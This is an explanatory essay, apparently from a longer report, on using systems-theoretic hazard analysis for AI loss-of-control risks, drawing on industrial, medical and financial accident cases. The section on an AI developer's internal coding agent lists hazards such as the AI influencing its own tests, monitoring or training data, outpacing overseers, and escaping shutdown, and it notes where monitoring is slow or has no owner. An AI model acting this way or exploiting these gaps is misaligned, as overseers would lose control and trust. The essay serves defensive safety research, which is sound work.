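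A long list does not guarantee safety either. Leveson describes an experienced team that analysed part of a fertiliser plant using HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for closing a valve, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

An analysis that starts from hazards can still be incomplete, because an analyst who overlooks a hazard will not look for the paths to it. This is a particular worry with AI, since *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds it unclear which hazardous events analysts should identify for the most advanced systems. But a group of experts can review and argue about a short list of hazards, which they could not do with several million sequences of events.

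### More kinds of harm than safety engineers used to count

Some complaints that AI safety is too broad concern the harms it covers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare how people now use the word "safety" with its usual meaning in engineering, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Writers on AI have extended the word to different kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder ones, such as reduced emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli count loss of control among the additions.

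Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this change is for the better. They suggest that it encourages a fuller assessment of risk and pushes developers to state which harms they have considered. But it has also caused disputes within the field and could make the word "safety" too vague to use. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that a government declaration on AI safety had stretched the concept to include "pretty much all values under the sun", and the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency having to prevent discrimination as well as injuries. They warn against treating everything as a safety issue, but also against a definition so narrow that it misses serious harms.

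Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether safety engineers can realistically take on the less tangible harms of AI. That is a fair question about engineers' skills and workload, but it does not make any particular analysis unbounded. In STPA, stakeholders limit the analysis by agreeing at the start which losses it will cover. Leveson says that the method can handle "most any type of loss", including damage to a company's reputation. An analyst studying loss of control can leave out emotional wellbeing without denying that it matters. If losing control led to mass deaths, this would be a safety problem under even the oldest definition of safety.

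The end of human control is harder to specify as a loss in its own right than death is, because people may disagree about whether it has happened. If a hospital's doctors accept 99% of an AI model's recommendations, they may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the model may be very good. Stakeholders who want to include this loss have to say what would count as evidence of it, such as a government being unable to reverse a policy it no longer wants. They also have to decide what they would give up to prevent it, because keeping people in charge of loans or medical diagnoses could make those services slower or less accurate.

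### Partial control and several designers

The sceptic's argument is about who controls what, so the most relevant sense of "unbounded" is the lack of a unified authority. Nobody controls every part of these scenarios, but the sceptic's conclusion does not follow, for three reasons.

The boundary rule requires only some control over what is inside the boundary, like the control airport staff have over a snowy runway. An AI developer has some control over the banks it supplies, and a banking regulator can make banks keep enough trained staff. Both can usefully draw the boundary to include things they only partly control.

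The sceptic could reply, probably rightly, that no designer has even partial control over everything in the scenario. A banking regulator in Brazil, for example, has almost no influence over how an American or Chinese company trains its models. Partial control therefore justifies wider boundaries than the sceptic allows, but it does not justify any one designer drawing the boundary around the whole world.

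The argument also assumes that one designer must handle the whole problem. Developers, regulators and legislators could divide it among themselves, each responsible for certain controls, as the designers of a train and of its doors do. Every part of the system could then have a controller even though nobody controls all of it. Some parts of these scenarios may really have no controller, but the sceptic's premises do not show this.

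But sharing the work can fail. Dulac and colleagues discuss the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, harbour, cargo, passengers, timetable and operation. They did not know how their decisions affected one another, and choices that may have been reasonable separately were dangerous together. Somebody has to examine how such decisions combine. A university researcher or an accident investigator could do this without having power over any of the parties, but people who do have power must then act on the findings.

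Finally, the sceptic assumes that a useful boundary must contain the whole scenario. Hazard analysts seldom draw one that does, as in the earlier example of the boundary at the chemical plant's fence. Similarly, an AI developer can work to keep its model off servers that the developer cannot shut down, without analysing how foreign police forces would respond to an escape. The sceptic may be right that any boundary useful to the developer leaves out part of the abrupt scenario, but the developer can still do useful work within it.

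The same reply is weaker for the gradual scenario. An escaping model has to leave its developer's servers, so the developer has a chance to stop it there. No bank or hospital has a similar chance to stop a whole society from becoming dependent on AI. A bank that analyses only itself leaves out most of what makes the situation dangerous. Someone has to analyse these institutions together, and several designers have to act on the results.

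### What an analyst still has to name

Despite these objections, the sceptic is partly right. Some accounts of losing control do not specify a system, a dangerous state or anyone who could prevent that state. An example would be the claim that AI will keep improving until human choices no longer matter. This may be a reasonable fear, but an analyst cannot work out from it what to study, what to prevent or whom to advise.

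An analyst can often make such a story more specific. For the ministry that lets a model settle benefit claims, the result might look like this:

| | Vague version | Version an analyst could use |
|---|---|---|
| System | Society | One country's benefit payments, including the ministry, its AI supplier and the courts that hear appeals |
| Dangerous state | Humans have lost their influence | The ministry cannot correct or replace the model within a month, and its staff cannot calculate payments without it |
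| Controllers | Humanity | Senior officials at the ministry, whom the legislature can overrule |

The specific scenario covers much less than the original fear. Analysts could write similar scenarios for hospitals, banks and tax offices, but they would still have to consider how these systems affect one another. For example, their emergency plans might all rely on hiring the same few specialists.

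More precise wording also helps with the most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety researchers widely regard goal misspecification (giving an AI system the wrong goal) as a hazard. It raises the question of whether this is a hazard only if the system is also superintelligent and deliberately scheming. Since the paper defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a wrong goal might qualify without either condition.

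In STPA, a model's wrong goal would count as a possible cause of a hazard, as a brake failure does, because it concerns only one component. The hazard itself might be that the model is changing important systems in ways nobody can stop in time. An analyst can study that hazard without first settling how intelligent the model is or whether it intends harm.

Naming the controllers may be the hardest part, and safety researchers have only begun to do it for AI. Barrett and colleagues limited their study of loss of control to a simple arrangement of controller and controlled process. They say their work does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that change their own training, or systems with no single controller. They also leave open whether their framework can be applied to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general.

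If nobody can yet name a controller, hazard analysis may have to wait, but other research can continue. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that treating the field as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some of its existing projects. For instance, economists could study how quickly institutions come to depend on AI, and political scientists could study who can still reverse that dependence. Their findings might identify the controllers that a hazard analyst needs.

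## How nested control structures divide one hazard among many controllers

Several controllers can share responsibility for a hazard that none of them controls alone, but the analyst then has to show what each one does and how their work fits together. Safety engineers usually arrange the controllers in a nested control structure, in which each layer constrains the one below and receives feedback from it.

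### Layers from the legislature to the workplace

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen drew an influential early version of a nested control structure, with legislators at the top, followed by regulators, company management and staff, and the work itself at the bottom. Researchers had usually studied each level separately. Political scientists might study the legislature, for example, and psychologists the machine operators.

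A passage by Rasmussen, quoted in Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, suggests why this was a mistake. Rasmussen writes that "the normal efforts of many actors in their respective daily work context" probably set the stage for an accident, as each responds to demands to produce more at lower cost. Eventually a small, ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets the accident off. If a safety measure had prevented that variation, something else would very likely have caused the accident later. A researcher who looked at only one level might see only sensible people doing their jobs.

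Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, criticises Rasmussen and his colleague Svedung for still explaining what happened at each level of the model as a chain of events, and for concentrating on responses to a hazard that had already occurred, such as shutting down a chemical plant. A shutdown works if the plant has a safe state to return to, but it helps less with a town's water supply or a patient's medicine, because cutting off either can also do harm.

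### One hierarchy for development and one for operation

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* replaces chains of events with control loops. Its general diagram, which represents a regulated American industry such as air transport, has one hierarchy for developing a technology and another for operating it. Legislatures, regulators and company management appear in both.

| Level | Constraints it passes down | Feedback it receives |
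|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, accidents |
| Regulators, courts, insurers, unions and industry associations | Regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties | Certification data, incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Status reports, risk assessments, incident reports |
| Project managers (development) | Safety standards for the design | Hazard analyses, progress reports |
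| Operations managers (operation) | Work instructions | Problem reports, audit reports, requests for changes |

Constraints become more specific at lower levels of the control structure. Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor that must not get too hot. The designers may decide to cool it with a condenser, which creates a new constraint that water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software controls the valves, the programmers receive a narrower constraint, that the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open. The programmers don't need to know the temperature at which the reactor becomes dangerous, but someone above them must have worked out that the valve rule will keep the reactor below it.

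Feedback becomes less detailed as it moves up the control structure. The manager of an oil refinery may need to know the condition of its safety equipment and whether staff follow the safety rules. The chief executive of the oil company needs less detail about each refinery but a broader view of everything the company owns. Each level can also fail in its own way. An operator can leave a valve shut, a manager can cancel the maintenance that keeps it working, and a regulator can approve the design without asking about the valve.

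Delays affect the whole structure. Standards can take years to write, so people at lower levels sometimes have to add their own controls before the official rules cover the technology.

The two hierarchies also depend on each other. An aircraft manufacturer controls an aircraft's design but not how airlines fly and maintain it. The manufacturer therefore has to tell the airlines what it assumed about the aircraft's use in its safety analysis, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs.

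### If A, then G

Assumptions of this kind link the levels, because a controller can usually guarantee safety only under certain conditions. The heart pacemaker is a simple example. Doctors sometimes need to program a pacemaker that is already inside a patient. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the makers of these devices originally assumed that the patients would be adults, who would lie quietly in the doctor's office during the programming. If A stands for the assumption and G for the guarantee, the makers' claim has this form:

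> If A (the patient is an adult who lies still), then G (programming the pacemaker is safe).

The makers can test whether this claim is true, but no test of a pacemaker will establish A. Other people decide which patients receive the device and how doctors program it. To conclude that patients are safe, the analyst needs a further step, which has to come from the level above:

> A is true, because hospitals give the device only to adults and keep them still.
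>
> Therefore G is true.

Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children. The original claim could still be correct, because "if A, then G" doesn't cover cases where A is false, but it no longer showed that patients were safe. Somebody had to restrict the device to adults again or redo the analysis with a weaker assumption. Computer scientists call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning and use it to check large programs one part at a time.

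Controls at the level above also depend on assumptions. A hospital can keep children from receiving the device only if its doctors follow the instructions and the manufacturer has included the restriction in them. An analyst who follows these assumptions upwards should eventually reach someone who can enforce the last one, such as a regulator. Otherwise the chain ends in something nobody controls, like the weather, and the designers have to plan for the worst case.

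People can't enforce an assumption they don't know about, so Leveson wants analysts to record their assumptions where others can find them later, and auditors to check whether they still hold. The controllers must also avoid relying on one another in a circle. If a factory's day shift assumes that the night shift tests the alarm, and the night shift assumes that the day shift does, each shift's safety plan may look complete even though nobody tests the alarm.

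### Assumptions nobody enforces

An American Milstar military satellite was lost in 1999 after someone preparing the rocket's flight software entered a constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. One team of independent reviewers checked the intended value, which was correct. Another team and the manufacturer's laboratory tested the software with substitute values. The quality assurance staff checked that the paperwork had the right signatures. These checks could show at most that the rocket would fly properly if the constants loaded into it were right. Nobody tested the software with the constants used in the flight, and each group thought that another was doing so.

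Gaps like this often appear where two controllers' responsibilities meet. Leveson cites an iron and steel plant that had frequent accidents at the boundary between its blast furnace and transport departments. The signal that showed transport workers the furnace's state had stopped working, and each department was waiting for the other to repair it. Faverge suggested that such problems get worse with more levels of management between the workers and their common manager. That manager may be a few levels up at a steel plant, but when a company, two ministries and a court share a hazard, their nearest common manager may be the head of government, or they may not have one.

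### Controllers that give conflicting orders

Two controllers can also govern the same process and give incompatible orders. In the Überlingen collision described earlier, the automatic system advised a Russian Tupolev to climb and a DHL cargo plane to descend, but a ground controller told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the ground controller and the DHL crew followed the automatic system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

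Each source of advice came with a guarantee and an assumption:

The aircraft will miss each other if both crews follow the automatic system or if both follow the ground controller.

Both statements were true. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that the crews would have avoided the collision if they had both followed the same source. But each followed a different one, so neither assumption held. Testing the automatic system more thoroughly or training the ground controller better might have made one of these guarantees more reliable, but the crews still would not have known which source to trust.

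The automatic system can partly compensate when one aircraft ignores its advice, by reversing the advice it gives to the other. Leveson points out that one aircraft did ignore the advice in this collision, and that press accounts did not explain why the DHL aircraft failed to reverse. Either the system never issued the reversal or the pilot did not follow it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, later decided that pilots should give priority to the automatic system.

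Shared control is common, and it carries a disproportionate share of the risk. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened where groups worked on the same thing, although these were only a small share of all work areas. Sharing control can also help, because two controllers who watch for the same danger may catch each other's mistakes if they exchange information and know who must act.

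### Drinking water in Ontario

Safety researchers have applied these ideas to whole sectors as well as to single machines and companies. One case began in May 2000, when heavy rain carried bacteria from manure into a well that supplied Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, Canada. More than 2,300 people fell ill and seven died. The town's water utility had added too little chlorine and falsified its records for years. Its manager, Stan Koebel, knew that a laboratory had found *E. coli* but told health officials that the water was fine. The provincial government argued that Koebel and the utility were solely responsible.

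Leveson has warned that investigators looking for someone to blame often stop once they find a suitable person. She therefore used STPA to design a control structure for Ontario's water from scratch, and then compared it with the real one. The hazard was that the public water system would expose people to dangerous contaminants. The first constraint was that water quality must not fall to a level that harms health. The second was that, if it does, the authorities must reduce people's exposure, for example by telling them to boil their water.

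Leveson's boundary took in the provincial government, its ministries, the local health department, the utility and the wells. As the analysis went on, it also brought in testing laboratories and controls on the use of land near wells. Comparing the duties with what happened shows how many controllers failed:

| Controller | Duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial government | Give its ministries adequate laws, money and oversight | Cut the environment ministry's budget by 42% without assessing the risk |
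| Environment ministry | Regulate and inspect water systems | Never required continuous monitoring at the vulnerable well, although its newer guidelines called for it |
| Testing laboratory | Report contamination to the authorities | Told only the utility, because it considered the results confidential |
| Local health department | Warn the public | Broadcast a warning on local radio that only about half the residents learned of that day |
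| Utility's commissioners | Oversee the utility | Concentrated on its finances |
| Utility's staff | Chlorinate the water and measure the chlorine | Often did neither properly |

The well's safety depended on limits to nearby farming that nobody enforced. It drew water from only 5 to 8 metres below the surface, through fractured rock, so manure on nearby fields could easily contaminate it. The existing controls could cope when farms typically kept 50 or 60 animals. Later, a single factory farm might keep 1,200 pigs and produce as much waste as 60,000 people. In 1978 environment ministry officials had suggested restricting land use around the well, but the province had not given the town the legal power to do so.

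The controllers also relied on one another. A 1998 inspection found that *E. coli* was appearing more often in the treated water and that the water contained too little chlorine. The local health inspector filed the report, assuming the environment ministry would deal with it, while the mayor assumed the utility would. The utility's commissioners accepted Koebel's promise to fix the problems, and the ministry, which was short of inspectors, never scheduled another visit.

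In Leveson's alternative structure, laboratories could send their results directly to the environment ministry as well as to the utility, so an operator could not hide bad results. Leveson believes there is a good argument that such a structure would have prevented the accident. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Leveson already had a detailed official report on the accident when designing the structure. The exercise therefore does not show that an analyst would have found the same weaknesses beforehand.

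Better reporting might not have been enough. In the first four months of 2000, the utility's previous laboratory notified the ministry of contamination five times. Each time, the ministry telephoned the utility and accepted its assurances. In January of that year, the ministry's own staff had warned the provincial government that the failure to monitor drinking water was a serious concern, and the government ignored the warning. Leveson acknowledges that no method for managing risk will work if managers refuse to manage it.

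### The withdrawal of Vioxx

American drug regulation presents a harder problem, because inaction is also dangerous. Engineers can usually prevent a missile from launching by accident without harming anyone. A regulator that keeps a drug off the market may protect some patients from its side effects but leave others without a treatment they need.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that long-term use nearly doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke. An FDA scientist, David Graham, linked the drug to more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths. Matthieu Couturier, then a student at MIT, analysed the case with STAMP, and *Engineering a Safer World* describes the results.

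The boundary enclosed the whole American system for keeping medicines safe, including Congress, the FDA, drug companies, researchers, medical journals, insurers, doctors and patients. The analysis began with two losses: a treatment harms patients, or patients do not get the treatment they need. It derived three hazards from these losses. The public might be exposed to an unsafe drug, people might take drugs unsafely, or patients might not receive an effective treatment.

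Couturier then matched each safety requirement with the controllers responsible for it and found no obvious gaps. Some requirements had several controllers. For instance, the FDA, the companies and doctors were all supposed to watch for harmful side effects. The structure looked strong on paper, so Couturier had to ask why it had not worked.

Merck had a strong financial reason to keep selling Vioxx, which earned it $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11% of its revenue. The FDA was also under pressure. By 2004, fees from drug companies paid for more than half the work of its drug division. Within that division, the office that studied side effects could recommend withdrawing a drug, but only the office that had approved the drug could order the withdrawal, and doing so could damage that office's own reputation.

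Couturier used system dynamics, a way of modelling how causes and effects feed back into one another, to show how these pressures built up. Two loops affected how often doctors prescribed a drug like Vioxx:

> More prescriptions → higher earnings → more advertising → more prescriptions
>
> More prescriptions → more reported side effects → fewer prescriptions

The second loop should restrain the first, but it acted too late, because doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone discovered the first severe side effects. Every controller had a formal duty, and several were supposed to notice the harm, yet the structure still allowed the danger to grow.

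Congress gave the FDA more powers in 2007. Couturier's model suggested that most of the changes would help, although a few could backfire. It also suggested that the reforms were too narrow, because they focused on the FDA and left in place many of the pressures on companies and doctors. Those pressures could gradually undo the improvements.

This is more useful than an explanation of the accident alone, since it gives legislators something to check before they change the law. But it was a prediction from a model, and evidence that the reforms later succeeded or failed as Couturier expected would make it more convincing. The system boundary also stopped at the American border, although Merck sold Vioxx in more than 80 countries. An analysis of the global market would have to cover dozens of other regulators and how quickly each learned what the others knew.

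### The collapse of Bear Stearns

Finance is a less obvious subject for a method that engineers developed for machines, because a bank has no reactor or aircraft at the bottom of its control structure. In *Engineering Financial Safety*, Spencer (2012) applied CAST, the version of STAMP for investigating accidents, to the March 2008 collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns, which a competitor quickly bought. Spencer examined how changes in technology and regulation had contributed to the collapse, and argued that a systematic, top-down analysis could explain more than traditional inquiries such as those ordered by Congress.

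Spencer drew the boundary around the failure of one bank rather than the whole financial crisis, and treated the wider changes as context. An analyst who wanted to prevent many banks from failing together would need to include the connections between banks in the system.

A financial analysis also has to look for controls that nobody thought of as safety measures. *Engineering a Safer World* mentions one explanation of the crisis in which bankers' self-interest had been such a control, because they had reason to be careful while their own money was at stake. When investment banks sold shares to the public, much of the risk passed to shareholders, who had little control over the bankers taking it.

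### Control structures that nobody designed

American drug regulation and Ontario's water system grew out of elections, lawsuits, business decisions and responses to earlier accidents. No one designed either as a whole, so a critic could object that engineering methods do not apply to them.

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that people can re-engineer even a system that nobody designed. They would identify the hazards, derive safety requirements, map the existing controllers and then decide what to change. Leveson compares this to air traffic control. Each airline wants its aircraft to land as soon as possible, but they cannot all land at a busy airport at once. Air traffic controllers keep the aircraft safely apart while giving the airlines as much freedom as they can.

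Nested control structures can be analysed however they came about, because whether a laboratory reports contamination to a ministry is a matter of fact. Changing them is harder, partly because the legislators and regulators with the power to redesign them are also parts of them, unlike an engineer designing a brake. In Ontario, the provincial government had the authority to repair the water controls and had itself dismantled many of them. When officials warned that these cuts could expose the environment ministry to lawsuits, the government passed a law that protected the ministry from some of them.

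A redesigned structure can also decay, which Leveson models with another feedback loop. When oversight has worked well for years, accidents are rare, and politicians may come to see inspections as red tape. When they cut inspections, nothing goes wrong immediately, which seems to confirm that the inspections were unnecessary. The pressure to make cuts eases only after an accident. A re-engineered social system therefore needs some way to notice when its controls are weakening, and somebody who will respond.

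Ontario eventually rebuilt its drinking water controls. It passed a Safe Drinking Water Act in 2002 and a Clean Water Act, which protects the sources of drinking water, in 2006. Both laws came after seven deaths and a long public inquiry.

### What the sector cases have in common

Most of these analyses explain a disaster that had already happened, so the analysts knew which well, drug or bank to study and could work backwards from the harm. *Forecasting failure* (2016) goes further, using publicly available data to argue that people could have predicted the failure of the American mortgage lender Countrywide Financial in 2007–2008. But the thesis appeared eight years later, when everyone knew which lender had failed and which figures mattered. A forecast made beforehand would have had to distinguish Countrywide from the lenders that survived, without raising too many false alarms.

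Some analyses identify risks in advance. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA created a new structure to keep safety decisions independent of budgets and schedules. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that NASA's own experts identified about 100 risks in the new structure, while a group at MIT using STAMP identified about 250, including all of NASA's. A small part of the difference arose because the MIT group included more controllers, such as Congress and the White House. The longer list is encouraging, although NASA may have considered some of the extra risks and discarded them. The analysis also covered one agency with a clear chain of command, which is easier to analyse than a sector full of competing companies.

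The sector cases also had regulators with legal power. Ontario's environment ministry could attach conditions to its approval of a well, and the FDA could remove a drug from sale. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had weaker powers over Bear Stearns, with legal authority over the bank's brokerage business but only a voluntary scheme for supervising the parent company. Leveson does not think a government regulator is always necessary. She would prefer companies to take responsibility themselves, since they directly control what they make, but government has to step in when they are unwilling or unable to do so.

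The analysts could advise Ontario to inspect its wells or Congress to strengthen the FDA. These recommendations were easier to act on because both bodies already had the necessary legal authority or could create it. Where no such body exists, analysts can use the same method to identify a missing control, but nobody has the authority to impose it. Among these cases, only Überlingen needed a rule binding companies in several countries, and aviation already had an international organisation that could set one.

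## What analyses bounded at a single organisation find and leave out

A company's managers have authority over nearly all its controls, so an analyst who draws the system boundary around the company always has somebody to advise. Carlucci and colleagues took this approach with an AI developer, studying an AI agent that writes and runs code inside the company, much like the model in the abrupt scenario.

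They did not have access to a real developer's operations. No developer publishes a full account of who controls its internal use of AI, so they wrote one for a generic company, based on published safety policies, risk reports, research and legislation. They gave this company substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code and limits on what the agent could reach. Then they asked what could still go wrong, using three methods:

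- Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a written plan for a system gives every control a controller and feedback.
- STPA is the four-step method described earlier.
- The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways in which ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm, even if nothing fails.

### Six losses and eight hazards

The six losses are outcomes that the developer and its executives would find unacceptable. They are the loss of intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Carlucci and colleagues concentrated on intellectual property and human control. They identified eight hazards:

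| Code | Hazard |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The AI has more permissions than its task requires |
| H-2 | AI output enters the company's systems without an effective independent check |
| H-3 | Critical monitoring data reaches people only after automated tools have filtered it |
| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| H-5 | The AI works on a problem outside the range for which the company has validated it |
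| H-6 | The AI works faster than overseers can detect problems and intervene |
| H-7 | The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge its safety |
| H-8 | Other systems depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version |

H-4 is the paper's main example. It can arise even when every part works as designed, for instance when a company installs a stronger model but keeps the monitoring it built for a weaker one. The corresponding safety constraint requires safeguards and oversight to always match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy.

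Two further constraints apply if the company breaks this one. It must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If losses have already occurred, it must halt the model, examine everything the model did while the safeguards were inadequate, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before restarting it. Meeting these constraints depends on knowing what the model can do, so a company whose tests underestimate a model could break the first one while believing that it was complying.

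### Duties with no named owner

The first method, STECA, produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Carlucci and colleagues found detailed public information about everyday controls, such as access limits and code review, but much less about who sets policy and coordinates the work. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
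- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting the model, or passing its work to people or a weaker model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced AI, requires the risk summaries and incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned all four tasks without saying so publicly. But outsiders can't check this, and the Walkerton case showed the danger of several officials each assuming that a task belongs to somebody else.

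The public documents describe the tools that restrict what the agent can do, but leave a similar gap by not identifying who writes the rules those tools enforce. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so they could easily miss a gradual loosening of the rules as a whole.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named executive can allow staff to use a model temporarily before its audit is complete, but that nobody has a matching power to narrow its use. But in their own table, the same executive can "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys its models, and engineers and the oversight team can stop individual copies of the agent. The clearer gap is that nobody is named as responsible for withdrawing a model already in use across the company, which the company would need to be able to do in an emergency.

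### Late orders and weakening safeguards

In the STPA part of the study, the controllers are the oversight team, the software engineers and the AI agent. One unsafe control action is the oversight team ordering the agent to stop only after it has produced something harmful. This is unsafe even if the order is correct and the agent obeys it.

Carlucci and colleagues give two explanations for such a delay. Staff may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. Where developers have published a figure, a suspicious case reaches a human reviewer about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. An AI agent can do a great deal in that time. The company could shorten its approval process, or slow the agent down enough for its overseers to keep up.

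FRAM revealed a slower danger, in which the same pressures can weaken all of the company's safeguards together. The same policies guide its developers, AI agent, code reviewers and monitoring team. Over several months, staff under pressure to work faster might allow more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each of these decisions may be reasonable on its own.

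Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses one problem in ten. If the checks are independent, then:

> problems that pass all three checks = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

If each of the company's three checks weakens until it misses three problems in ten, and the checks miss problems independently, 27 problems in 1,000 get past all three. If they instead come to miss exactly the same problems, 300 in 1,000 get through, as many as with a single check.

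The evidence for this drift is indirect. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They inferred the drift from how the company's activities depend on one another, and say that operational data would be needed to confirm it. They therefore recommend that regulators consider requiring regular figures, such as the time between an alert and an intervention, or the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would receive the details in confidence.

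### The case for stopping at the company's edge

Carlucci and colleagues give two reasons for their narrow boundary. The first is that harms such as mass death are losses to society, so they belong in an analysis of society. The same event can cause different losses at each level. If somebody steals a model, the developer loses valuable property, while society faces the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. The second reason is that mixing the levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

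The second reason is stronger. Even with only three controllers, their STPA produced about 250 loss scenarios, which were too detailed to be useful until they grouped them into a few dozen general types. Adding competitors, regulators and foreign governments would have produced many more. The narrow boundary also leads to advice that a specific person can act on. A chief executive could decide this week who has the authority to withdraw a model, but nobody in particular can act on a requirement that society keep its safeguards up to date.

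The first reason is less convincing, because the boundary rule restricts hazards, not losses. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also drew the boundary around an AI company and listed six losses to that company. But Mylius noted that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as compromised national security. Carlucci and colleagues mention serious harm to society in their definition of loss of control but do not list it among their six losses.

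The omission could affect which hazards a company tackles first. Carlucci and colleagues lack the data to rank the hazards, so they leave the ranking to developers. If halting a suspect model for a week would cost a developer $50 million, and the worst listed outcome is the theft of code worth $20 million, executives might reasonably keep the model running. That decision would be much harder to justify if the list also included deaths.

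### Rivals, customers, states and stolen models

Even with a longer list of losses, the company's boundary would still leave out people and organisations that affect whether those losses occur.

For example, a company's willingness to keep its own safety constraints can depend on its competitors, which are outside its boundary. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. This commitment resembles the constraint for H-4. Anthropic substantially revised its policy in February 2026. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post about the change, one of the people responsible for it pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar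 ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

An analysis of one company can still take some account of competitive pressure. In one scenario that Mylius describes, staff detect a serious problem but delay shutting down the AI because of competitive pressure to finish their research. The company could give its security staff the authority to overrule research managers. This would make the company less likely to give in to the pressure, but would not remove it.

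The study by Carlucci and colleagues covers only AI that a developer uses internally, so it leaves out customers and has little to offer on the gradual scenario. H-8 shows how much this boundary matters. Engineers inside the company can look for systems that would stop working if they switched off the AI, and redesign them. But if a foreign ministry can't pay benefits without the AI, the developer may not know, and has no authority to change the ministry's systems.

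When an analysis covers only the developer, the state appears mainly as a source of legal duties. An analyst can ask whether the developer sends its incident reports on time, but not whether the regulator reads them or has the staff to respond. At Walkerton, an analysis of only the laboratory that repeatedly warned the environment ministry would have found that the laboratory had done its job, but not that the ministry did little with the warnings.

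States can also be attackers. The generic company designs its security to resist criminals and less sophisticated insiders, and leaves attacks by nation states out of scope. A company may have good reason to set this limit, since defending against a government is expensive. But the worst case in STPA should include a capable and hostile government. If such a government stole a model, H-4 could arise again where the developer had no control over the safeguards.

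A developer could write down what it assumes about these outsiders instead of analysing them all itself. It might assume, for example, that no government will try to steal the model or that the regulator will respond to a report within a day. Someone at a higher level could then check the assumptions, as in the "if A, then G" reasoning used for the pacemaker.

Analysts in other fields also draw the system boundary where it is convenient. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applied STPA to radiotherapy in a single hospital department. The analysts acknowledged that they had left out the wider hospital, equipment vendors and regulators, and that including them could have helped show whether the treatment programme was effective and sustainable.

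### An intelligence agency with one control loop

Barrett and colleagues drew an even tighter boundary, around a single control loop in which human controllers oversee a process that contains an AI. The controllers send commands through an actuator, which might install an update or carry out an emergency shutdown, and receive information through a sensor. The study covers only the period when the system is in use, so it leaves out design and training.

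Their example is a hypothetical national intelligence agency with legal access to the chats of people it suspects of planning terrorism. An AI agent reads the messages and alerts a human intelligence officer if it finds a plan for a bombing. Other staff check samples of flagged and unflagged messages, compare the AI's results with information from elsewhere, and adjust the AI if necessary.

The section on system boundaries describes this arrangement and places the intelligence officer inside the controlled process along with the AI. It mentions the messaging company that supplies the chats, but not as a controller. The control structure also has no court, minister or parliamentary committee, although in many countries such bodies decide what an intelligence agency may read.

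Within these limits, the analysis finds problems that the agency could correct. Staff might depend on the AI so heavily that they keep using it after it makes mistakes. They might miscalculate its error rate and make the wrong adjustment. A slow approval process might delay an update while terrorists change the language they use.

The listed loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is that a bombing threat goes unidentified. The victims would be members of the public, although the boundary encloses only part of one agency. This is good evidence that an analysis of one organisation can include harm to society without covering all of society. The two papers treat such losses differently, even though Sean Fillingham is an author of both.

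However, the agency's perspective still affects which losses count. A false alarm could violate innocent people's privacy or make them suspects. Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms mainly as something to keep within design limits, although one row of a later table mentions the people affected. A boundary critic would ask who represents those people. If wrongful surveillance were on the list of losses, the analyst would need constraints on what the AI may flag, and probably a court or watchdog to enforce them.

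The paper is open about its omissions. As well as the systems with no single controller mentioned earlier, it sets aside:

- higher layers of control, such as senior management and regulators
- harm that arises when separate systems containing AI interact
- AI that assists the human controller or acts as the controller itself
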